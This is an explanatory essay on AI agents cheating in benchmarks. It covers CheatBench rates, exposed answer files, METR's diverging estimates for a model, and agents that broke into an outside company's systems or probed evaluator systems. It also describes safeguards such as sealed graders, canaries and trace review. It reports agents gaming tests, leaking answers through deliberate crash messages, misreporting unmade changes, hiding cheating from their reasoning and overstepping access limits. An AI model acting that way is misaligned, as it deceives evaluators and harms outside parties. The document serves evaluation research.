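Searching ordinary logs works only if the tests happen to contain a shortcut and the auditor recognises its use. CAIS avoided this problem by planting shortcuts in CheatBench, which it released in September 2026. Its ten task categories include mathematics, programming and office work. Each scenario contains something that could lead the agent to a ready-made answer, and the instructions do not expressly forbid using it, as Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) explains.

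Infobae reports rates from 48.2 percent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 percent for Grok 4.6. In one run, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that looking at them would be wrong, then opened the file. In later results reported by IT Brew, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent, while Grok was at 78 percent.

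*CheatBench* (2026) produces these figures by averaging ten categories equally, though it scores them in different ways. The figures are therefore not the chance that an agent will cheat on a given task, although IT Brew calls them cheating probabilities. In software engineering, a task counts as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt, so an agent that cheats in 10 percent of attempts and gets five tries at a task would be positive about 41 percent of the time. The average also hides large differences between categories. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 percent of certain game tasks and in all of the office-work scenarios.

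CheatBench's rates apply only to situations with a planted temptation, so they do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary tests. A low rate is not evidence of general honesty either, since according to CheatBench it means only that the agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". Another tracker, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, uses different scenarios and gives rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Because the models and the scenarios both differ, comparing these rates with CheatBench's can't show whether OpenAI's newer model is more honest.

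Software developers can accidentally leave shortcuts available to agents. In *Chasing the Public Score* (April 2026), Chen, Lau and colleagues studied agents that had to write prediction programs. The agents' working files contained the correct answers to the public evaluation examples, while the answers to a private set were hidden. After each round, a simulated user told the agent its public score and asked for a better one.

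In a pilot with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all ten runs reached a perfect public score, but average accuracy on the hidden examples stayed near 81 percent. The agents had used the exposed answers. The 19-point gap revealed the cheating because the agents couldn't access the hidden answers. If those answers had also been on the web, both scores could have risen.

In the main study, 13 agents each attempted 34 tasks three times. The researchers found such behaviour in 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30 percent, and in at least one run of every task. In a separate comparison, it appeared sooner when users applied more pressure, starting on average in round 20 under the mildest pressure and in round 4 under the strongest. Explicitly telling the agents not to exploit the public answers cut the share of affected runs from 100 to 8.3 percent.

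In this study, agents that did better on hidden data also tended to cheat more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds (1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly). AISI and Dreadnode found no such relation. AISI tested only a few models, all advanced, which makes a relation hard to detect, but Dreadnode's models ranged from very weak to very strong. The relation may therefore depend on the opportunity to cheat.

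### What auditors showed to be possible

Nobody told the agents in these studies to cheat, although CheatBench contained planted opportunities to do so and Chen and colleagues applied pressure. Auditors who deliberately look for loopholes instead measure how high a score an agent could get without doing the work.

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could exploit weaknesses in how eight well-known agent tests were built to score at or near 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on a seventh and 73 percent on the eighth, according to R&D World. The team then automated the search for such flaws with BenchJack, an auditing program presented in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026). BenchJack looks for flaws in a test and tries to exploit them to get the highest possible score without performing the tasks. It reached near-perfect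 scores on most of the ten tests it audited, according to Kouremetis and colleagues.

These results are good evidence that the tests were insecure, but they don't indicate that the agents on the leaderboards cheated. An agent that doesn't look for loopholes may get a legitimate score on a badly protected test. Still, a high score on such a test is weak evidence of skill until someone has examined the traces.

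Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 traces from 15 tests for signs that cheating had affected real scores. They required evidence that the test left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the resulting work received undeserved credit. An agent that opened a hidden file but did not use it would not count, though it would under a method that counts attempts. They waived the second requirement only when the scoring itself was faulty, as on one test that gave an empty submission full marks.

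The share of passing traces with misleading scores varied widely between tests. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, it was 67.0 percent (331 of 494), mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied from it. On AutoLab, it was 66.7 percent (24 of 36). No other test exceeded 21.7 percent, and five had no cases. For five of the tests, the researchers had audited only traces that already looked suspicious, so those percentages are not rates for the whole test.

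Shao and colleagues could estimate how much a shortcut inflated the score only in the five cases where they had a comparable result without it. The inflation ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. On Frontier Science, for example, traces that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.403. The researchers did not choose the five cases at random, so the range does not describe the typical effect of cheating.

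A language model did the initial judging here too. On 53 hand-labelled traces, it caught 29 of the 38 that had copied from the source and wrongly flagged two of the 12 labelled honest. The count for Frontier Science may therefore be too low.

### Three results for one model

Cheating can make a test's main result almost meaningless even when the evaluator detects it. METR summarises an agent's ability as a *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

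METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some runs, the agent extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
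| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. To see how estimates can differ, suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80 percent if they count as successes. Each choice assumes something about what the agent would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have solved none of the five, and counting them as successes assumes it would have solved all five.

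Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those five tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if agents tend to cheat when they are stuck. Discarding Sol's runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about Sol's limits, which explains why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. This rule gives an agent no reward for cheating, but the estimate probably understates the agent's ability, since Opus 4.8 solved far more of Dreadnode's tasks legitimately once it had been told not to cheat. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

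### Agents that left the test

Some failures have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this motive from what the agents did and wrote. The inference calls for caution because AISI found that agents often leave cheating out of their written reasoning.

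In a smaller incident at AISI, staff accidentally set up a cybersecurity task with no legitimate solution. The agent kept looking for another way to pass and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from a service on the open internet. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

Marking a run as a failure does not undo the harm to a company that the agent attacked. The extent of that harm depends on what the agent could access, which its score does not measure.

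### Why do agents cheat?

One explanation for the cheating is that developers have trained agents to do it by rewarding scores. CAISI notes that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as programming, and that this training can strengthen shortcuts as well as honest solutions. AISI thinks training methods substantially influence cheating, because in its tests the rate of cheating did not simply follow ability. Kouremetis and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Apollo Research and OpenAI, which found that reinforcement learning made models more sensitive to what a grader prefers than to what the user or developer intends.

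But most of the evidence for this view is indirect. Evaluators who compare finished models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in many other ways. The explanation also does not imply that training must make models cheat. Some recent models rarely do, which suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour, unless those models have only become better at recognising traps.

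Unclear instructions are another possible explanation. An agent with a search tool and no rule against using it might reasonably assume that published solutions are allowed, since programmers look them up all the time. AISI found that models often described their actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. But if misunderstanding were the only cause, a clear rule would stop the behavior.

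Dreadnode's standard instruction was such a rule, and it cut attempts from 33.0 to 18.6 percent. The severe instruction cut them to 8.5 percent, but it combined a more detailed rule with a warning about monitoring and a threat of failure, so the further drop could come from better understanding or from the prospect of being caught. Misunderstanding cannot explain seven of the runs under the severe instruction, because the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

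The test itself may also be at fault. Kouremetis and colleagues report that in 2025 METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on its general tasks and in over 30 percent on a set of research engineering tasks. R&D World gives a rate of 100 percent on some of the research tasks, where the model could see the scoring function. CAISI found that several models had used unintended solutions on the same few CVE-Bench tasks. When many agents pass a task in the same unintended way, the cause is more likely to be the task than a peculiarity of any one model.

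It is sometimes doubtful whether the agent did anything wrong. One AutoLab task asked for an efficient sorting procedure, but the best one was already public. The agent wrote out the published answer and received full marks, and there was no sign that it had searched for the answer. A knowledgeable engineer would probably have done the same. Shao and colleagues counted the score as misleading because the test was supposed to measure discovery, but that is an objection to the choice of task.

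A flawed test does not explain why agents respond differently to the same flaw. On CheatBench, every model met the same kind of planted shortcuts, but cheating rates ranged from 11 to 78 percent. An evaluator can partly separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If an agent stops cheating when the instructions become explicit, it may have misunderstood what was allowed. If it continues, and other models given the same task and rule do not cheat, its training is the more likely cause. AISI's impossible task would still have been hard to classify, because the staff had made an honest pass impossible and the agent had also gone outside the limits they set.

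## Why do the failures differ, and what should a test do about it?

A vehicle that fails at its task nearly always gets a lower score, but a software agent can fail and still pass the test. The table compares the two kinds of system on this and five other points.

| | Vehicles and robots | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause of failure | Worn or weak parts, sensing errors, software crashes, bad plans | Lost plans, misused tools, poor transfer to new tasks, shortcuts |
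| Effect on the score | Nearly always lowers it | Lowers it, or raises it through an undeserved pass |
| Visible without the trace? | The failure usually is, but its cause often isn't | A failed run is, but an undeserved pass looks like a real one |
| Repeatability | Runs are expensive, and weather, ground and wear change between them | Runs are usually cheap, but results vary |
| Do copies fail alike? | They share software faults but not worn parts | They share every weakness of the model, though chance affects each run |
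| Harm outside the test | Limited to what the machine can physically reach | Extends to any system the agent can reach over a network |

Software also has something like equipment failure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine language models on nine tests of programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. On three of the tests, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in 40 to 56 percent of failed runs. The researchers could not tell how many of those runs would have succeeded without the obstacle.

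Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. But a full test could cost thousands of dollars for a single model, so they ran most tests only once. Repeating a run later may not test the same model. One provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, without notice.

Shared weaknesses matter most when many copies are in use. If an agent takes a certain shortcut in 5 percent of test runs, a thousand copies doing similar work will take it about 50 times.

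A score is a poor measure of harm for both kinds of system. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web tests give an agent zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details.

### Is the cause the body or the score?

One explanation is that vehicles are physical machines. A truck in soft sand is stuck whatever its software computes, and its parts wear out. The other is that developers train software agents to raise a score, and the agents can often access the system that calculates it.

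Both explanations fit the desert races and the agents that looked up answers on the web, because the vehicles had bodies and could not alter their own timing, while the agents had no bodies and could access the answers. Learned controllers in simulators and software agents in sealed environments are better evidence, because neither group has a body but the two differ in what they can access.

| Case | Body? | Trained or selected to raise a score? | Route to an undeserved score? | Result |
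|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert race vehicles | Yes | No | No | Failures lowered the result |
| Agents in the CoinRun game | No | Yes | None known | Failures on new levels lowered the score |
| Simulated aircraft brakes | No | Yes | A numerical error | Fatal landings got perfect scores |
| Software agents with web access | No | Yes, in part | Published answers | Many passes involved cheating |
| Software agents in a sealed environment | No | Yes, in part | Mostly closed | Attempts to cheat did not raise the final score |

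The CoinRun agents and the aircraft brakes both existed only in simulation, and a score shaped both. Only the brakes got undeserved scores, and only their test had a flaw that rewarded a bad result, so the lack of a body cannot explain the difference. Having a body does not always prevent undeserved scores either. The simulated robot hand deceived people who judged it from video by appearing to hold an object, and a real hand filmed by a real camera could do the same.

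The sealed case comes from *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each software agent had 12 or 24 hours to write a second agent that would solve problems in mathematics, science, programming, software repair or command-line work. The first agent could try out the second on a development set, but the final score came from a test set the first agent had not seen. The answers and the grader were in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files.

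Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of model and subject three times each, for a total of 117 runs. An auditing agent flagged five runs for cheating, and the researchers report that the cheating did not raise the test score in any of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex produced three of the flagged runs and scored worse in those than in its others. In mathematics, for example, it scored 1.7 percent in the flagged run and 25.0 and 38.3 percent in the other two.

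The second explanation therefore fits better. Training probably affects whether an agent looks for a shortcut, and access determines whether the shortcut raises the score. The evidence about training is weaker, because nobody ran the same models with and without score-based training.

A direct test of access would give the same agents the same tasks in open and sealed environments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses this design. Its ordinary environment keeps the grading scripts where the agent works, which the paper describes as common practice. The hardened environment protects those files, limits access to others and checks intermediate steps. Because the two environments differ in several ways, comparing them can show the combined effect of the protections but not which one matters most.

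The robot's body still explains the burned-out motors, the cost of repeating a race and the limited range of physical harm. It also makes a test more trustworthy when the score depends on what physically happened. But a learned driver that could write to its own timing unit could change its own result, just as a repair program could by editing its own checks. Anyone testing a learned robot should therefore find out what its software can access.

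### What the three rules leave open

In 2005, hiding the route from the developers was enough to hide it from the vehicle too. Once the race began, the vehicle had no source to consult about how to drive the next mile, but a software agent may have one during its test. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to repair Ansible, a program for managing computers. The evaluator had withheld the answer from the developer, but the repaired version and the hidden tests were both in the agent's container. The agent ran the tests, confirmed that its files matched the repaired version exactly, and submitted them.

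Banning human help rules out a remote driver, so a vehicle has to rely on its own software. The same ban does not stop a software agent from using a solution that somebody published years earlier or getting help from another model. Lu and colleagues therefore required each program to use only the model assigned to it. Keeping people out of the run also means that nobody is there to notice when the agent starts to do damage. DARPA kept a stop switch for this reason, and a software test needs monitoring that can cut the agent off.

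DARPA fixed the prize in advance, so it could not choose a winner on impressions, and a vehicle could improve its time only by driving. A fixed scoring rule also prevents favouritism in tests of software agents, but an agent can still fake a pass. If the evaluator has promised credit for every passed check and said nothing about cheating, the promise in effect covers faked passes too.

### Putting the grader out of reach

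The most important added safeguard is to keep the answers and the grader where the agent cannot read or change them. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, this worked as follows:

1. The agent wrote its program in one container and submitted it to a service in another.
2. The service ran the program on the development set and returned the score, with a list of which problems were right.
3. When the time was up, a verification program supplied a secret code that unlocked the test set, and the service graded the program on it.
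4. An auditing agent then examined the trace and the program.

The agent could not enter the container that held the answers, but the service ran the agent's submitted program there and returned error messages in full. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited this by writing a program that crashed on purpose, with a question and its answer in the error message. By repeating this, it extracted all 591 science questions in the development set, with their answers.

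The stolen answers did not help on the test, which used 198 different questions from another source. Withholding the test set protected the score after the separation failed. Shorter error messages would have prevented the theft, but they would have made it harder for an honest agent to correct its program.

The grader should also check what the agent changed, rather than what it claims to have changed. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has 40 tasks for personal assistants that work with calendars, email and files. After each run, a hidden program inspects the state of those applications. In a variant where agents only had to describe their changes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6. With so few tasks, part of the increase may be chance, but we would expect an increase if agents sometimes describe a calendar entry they failed to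 create.

Evaluators can check whether an agent has accessed protected material by planting random marker values in places an honest agent has no reason to visit. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends this and argues that if an agent reproduces a marker, nobody should trust its score. The markers take almost no effort to add, but they don't detect an agent that reads the protected material without repeating a marker.

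The same paper suggests hiring an agent to attack the test before anyone else takes it. If the agent spends, say, $10,000 without breaking in, the evaluator can treat the test as reasonably secure. But a failed attack is weak evidence if the attacker did not really try. When Lu and colleagues told leading models to break their evaluation, the models nearly always refused. The researchers then gave agents the ordinary task without the access key their programs needed, and seven of eight runs broke the rules. The refusals alone would have made the test look much safer than it was.

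### Restricting the network

An agent that repairs public software can often find the real repair online. It may also find it offline, because a repository's stored history can include later versions. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes blocking both routes on SWE-bench Verified. A few tasks then became impossible to grade, because the reference repair also had to pass without a network connection. Removing these and a few tasks with unrelated defects left 483 of the 500 tasks.

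Losing 17 tasks matters little, but the loss of realism may matter more. Programmers look things up, and AISI deliberately left internet access on in one cybersecurity evaluation because a capable human attacker would have it. If the agent's job includes research, an evaluator could provide saved web pages instead of internet access, though someone would have to check that they contained no answers.

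Closing the network does not stop an agent from using answers the model memorised in training or answers inside the container. In the Ansible case, the agent needed no network connection.

### Writing new tasks

An agent cannot look up or remember the answer to a task that nobody has published. Liang and colleagues automated most of the work of writing such tasks. One language model wrote each task, its answer and the program that checks it, and another model looked for faults. Tasks needed 2.67 rounds of repair on average before people reviewed them.

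Each accepted task cost about $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build, not counting the runs that tested models on it. At that price, the 800 held-out tasks needed to detect a 5-point held-out gap would cost $28,000 to $32,000. An evaluator would have to pay that amount again whenever the tasks leaked.

New tasks can still be too familiar. One model wrote all 40 tasks, so they may share its patterns, and a developer could use the published method to generate similar tasks for training. New tasks can also contain new grading errors, and if the grader is unprotected, they are as easy to cheat on as old ones.

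### Reading the traces

Evaluators can close only the routes they have thought of. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that better test design will never replace reading the traces. It also notes that some behaviour does not show in the score. OpenAI's o3 once searched for a leaked solution without finding it, and the result looked like any other failure.

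Traces can also reveal scores that are too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring error that had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 percent. They claim that a score cannot support conclusions about ability, usefulness and safety unless the traces are read too, but not that reading them is sufficient.

Such a review for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer to an AssistantBench task online. Kapoor and colleagues had used the public tasks from AssistantBench, a web research test. On an airline customer service test, the review found an error in the harness supplied with the test. The harness used real test tasks as worked examples, so every model had seen some of the answers. The researchers discarded those runs, which had cost about $1,000. Reviewing a few trial runs first would have been much cheaper.

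The text collected from the models came to 2.5 billion tokens. Even if nine tenths of it were repetition, one person working full-time would need roughly six years to read the rest. Evaluators therefore let language models do the first reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing model a list of known ways to cheat on each test, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. An "other" category covers methods that nobody expected.

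The reviewing models make mistakes, and evaluators know more about their false alarms than about the cases they miss. People checked 116 of the cases flagged for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and agreed with 87 to 100 percent of them, depending on the test. But they checked whether agents had broken an instruction or verified their own work, so the figures don't directly measure how well the method detects cheating. The researchers did not estimate how many cases the models missed, because those are much harder to find in long traces.

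In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the auditing agent and a person gave the same verdict on all eight runs in which Lu and colleagues withheld the access key. Seven of those runs contained violations. An auditor that misses one violation in three would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time, so eight runs are too few to show that the auditing agent is reliable. They provide even less evidence about false alarms, because only one of the runs was honest.

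Agents often don't mention cheating in their written reasoning, so a reviewer should give more weight to the files an agent opened and the pages it visited than to its explanation.

### Deciding how cheating counts

The remaining safeguard is to state before the test what counts as cheating and how it will affect the score. This takes little effort, but cheating can be hard to define. CAISI found agents that crashed a server by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended security flaw. If the task only said to put the server out of action, those agents were following their instructions.

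An evaluator can also put the rule in the agent's instructions. In *CheatBench*, reminders such as "Don't cheat!" sometimes reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. People seldom add such reminders, so a test that includes them may understate how often the agent cheats in ordinary use. To measure both ability and honesty, an evaluator should run the test with and without the rule.

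The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 held-out tasks, 25 of them by cheating, and agent B passes 45, two of them by cheating. A ranks first if every pass counts, but B ranks first, 43 to 35, if passes obtained by cheating are excluded.

| Question | Figure to use | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often did the grader accept the agent's work? | All passes | 60 | 45 |
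| How many tasks did it solve legitimately? | Passes without cheating | 35 | 43 |
| How likely is it that an accepted result came from cheating? | Cheated passes as a share of all passes | 42% | 4% |
| How many tasks could it have solved legitimately? | A range | 35 to 60 | 43 to 45 |

A ranks first by passes, but B ranks first by legitimate solutions. Someone choosing an agent to repair software without supervision should look at the second and third rows, where B is ahead. The first row is useful to someone who accepts any route to the result, but that person would not call those 25 passes cheating. That row also helps the evaluator, because a large difference between the first two rows is a sign that the test needs better protection.

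Dropping the runs with successful cheating would put A ahead again, with 35 successes in 75 runs (47 percent) to B's 43 in 98 (44 percent). That comparison rests on the doubtful assumption that A would have done as well on the discarded tasks as on the rest. METR's 71-hour estimate for Sol rests on a similarly doubtful assumption.

The difference in cheating is the best-supported difference between the two agents. If their results vary independently, the gap of 23 tasks is about five times its standard error. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points for both passes and legitimate solutions, so A's lead of 15 passes is about twice the standard error, and B's lead of 8 legitimate solutions could easily be chance.

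Missed cheating would mostly affect A. If trace review caught only three quarters of the cheating, A's 25 detected cases would imply about 33 real ones, leaving 27 legitimate solutions. B would lose less than one legitimate solution.

These figures don't show which agent is more capable, because A never showed what it could do on the 25 tasks without cheating. The evaluator can find out by closing the routes A used and running those tasks again. B would stay ahead if A then solved fewer than eight of them legitimately, while A would move ahead if it solved more than ten, whatever happened on B's two.
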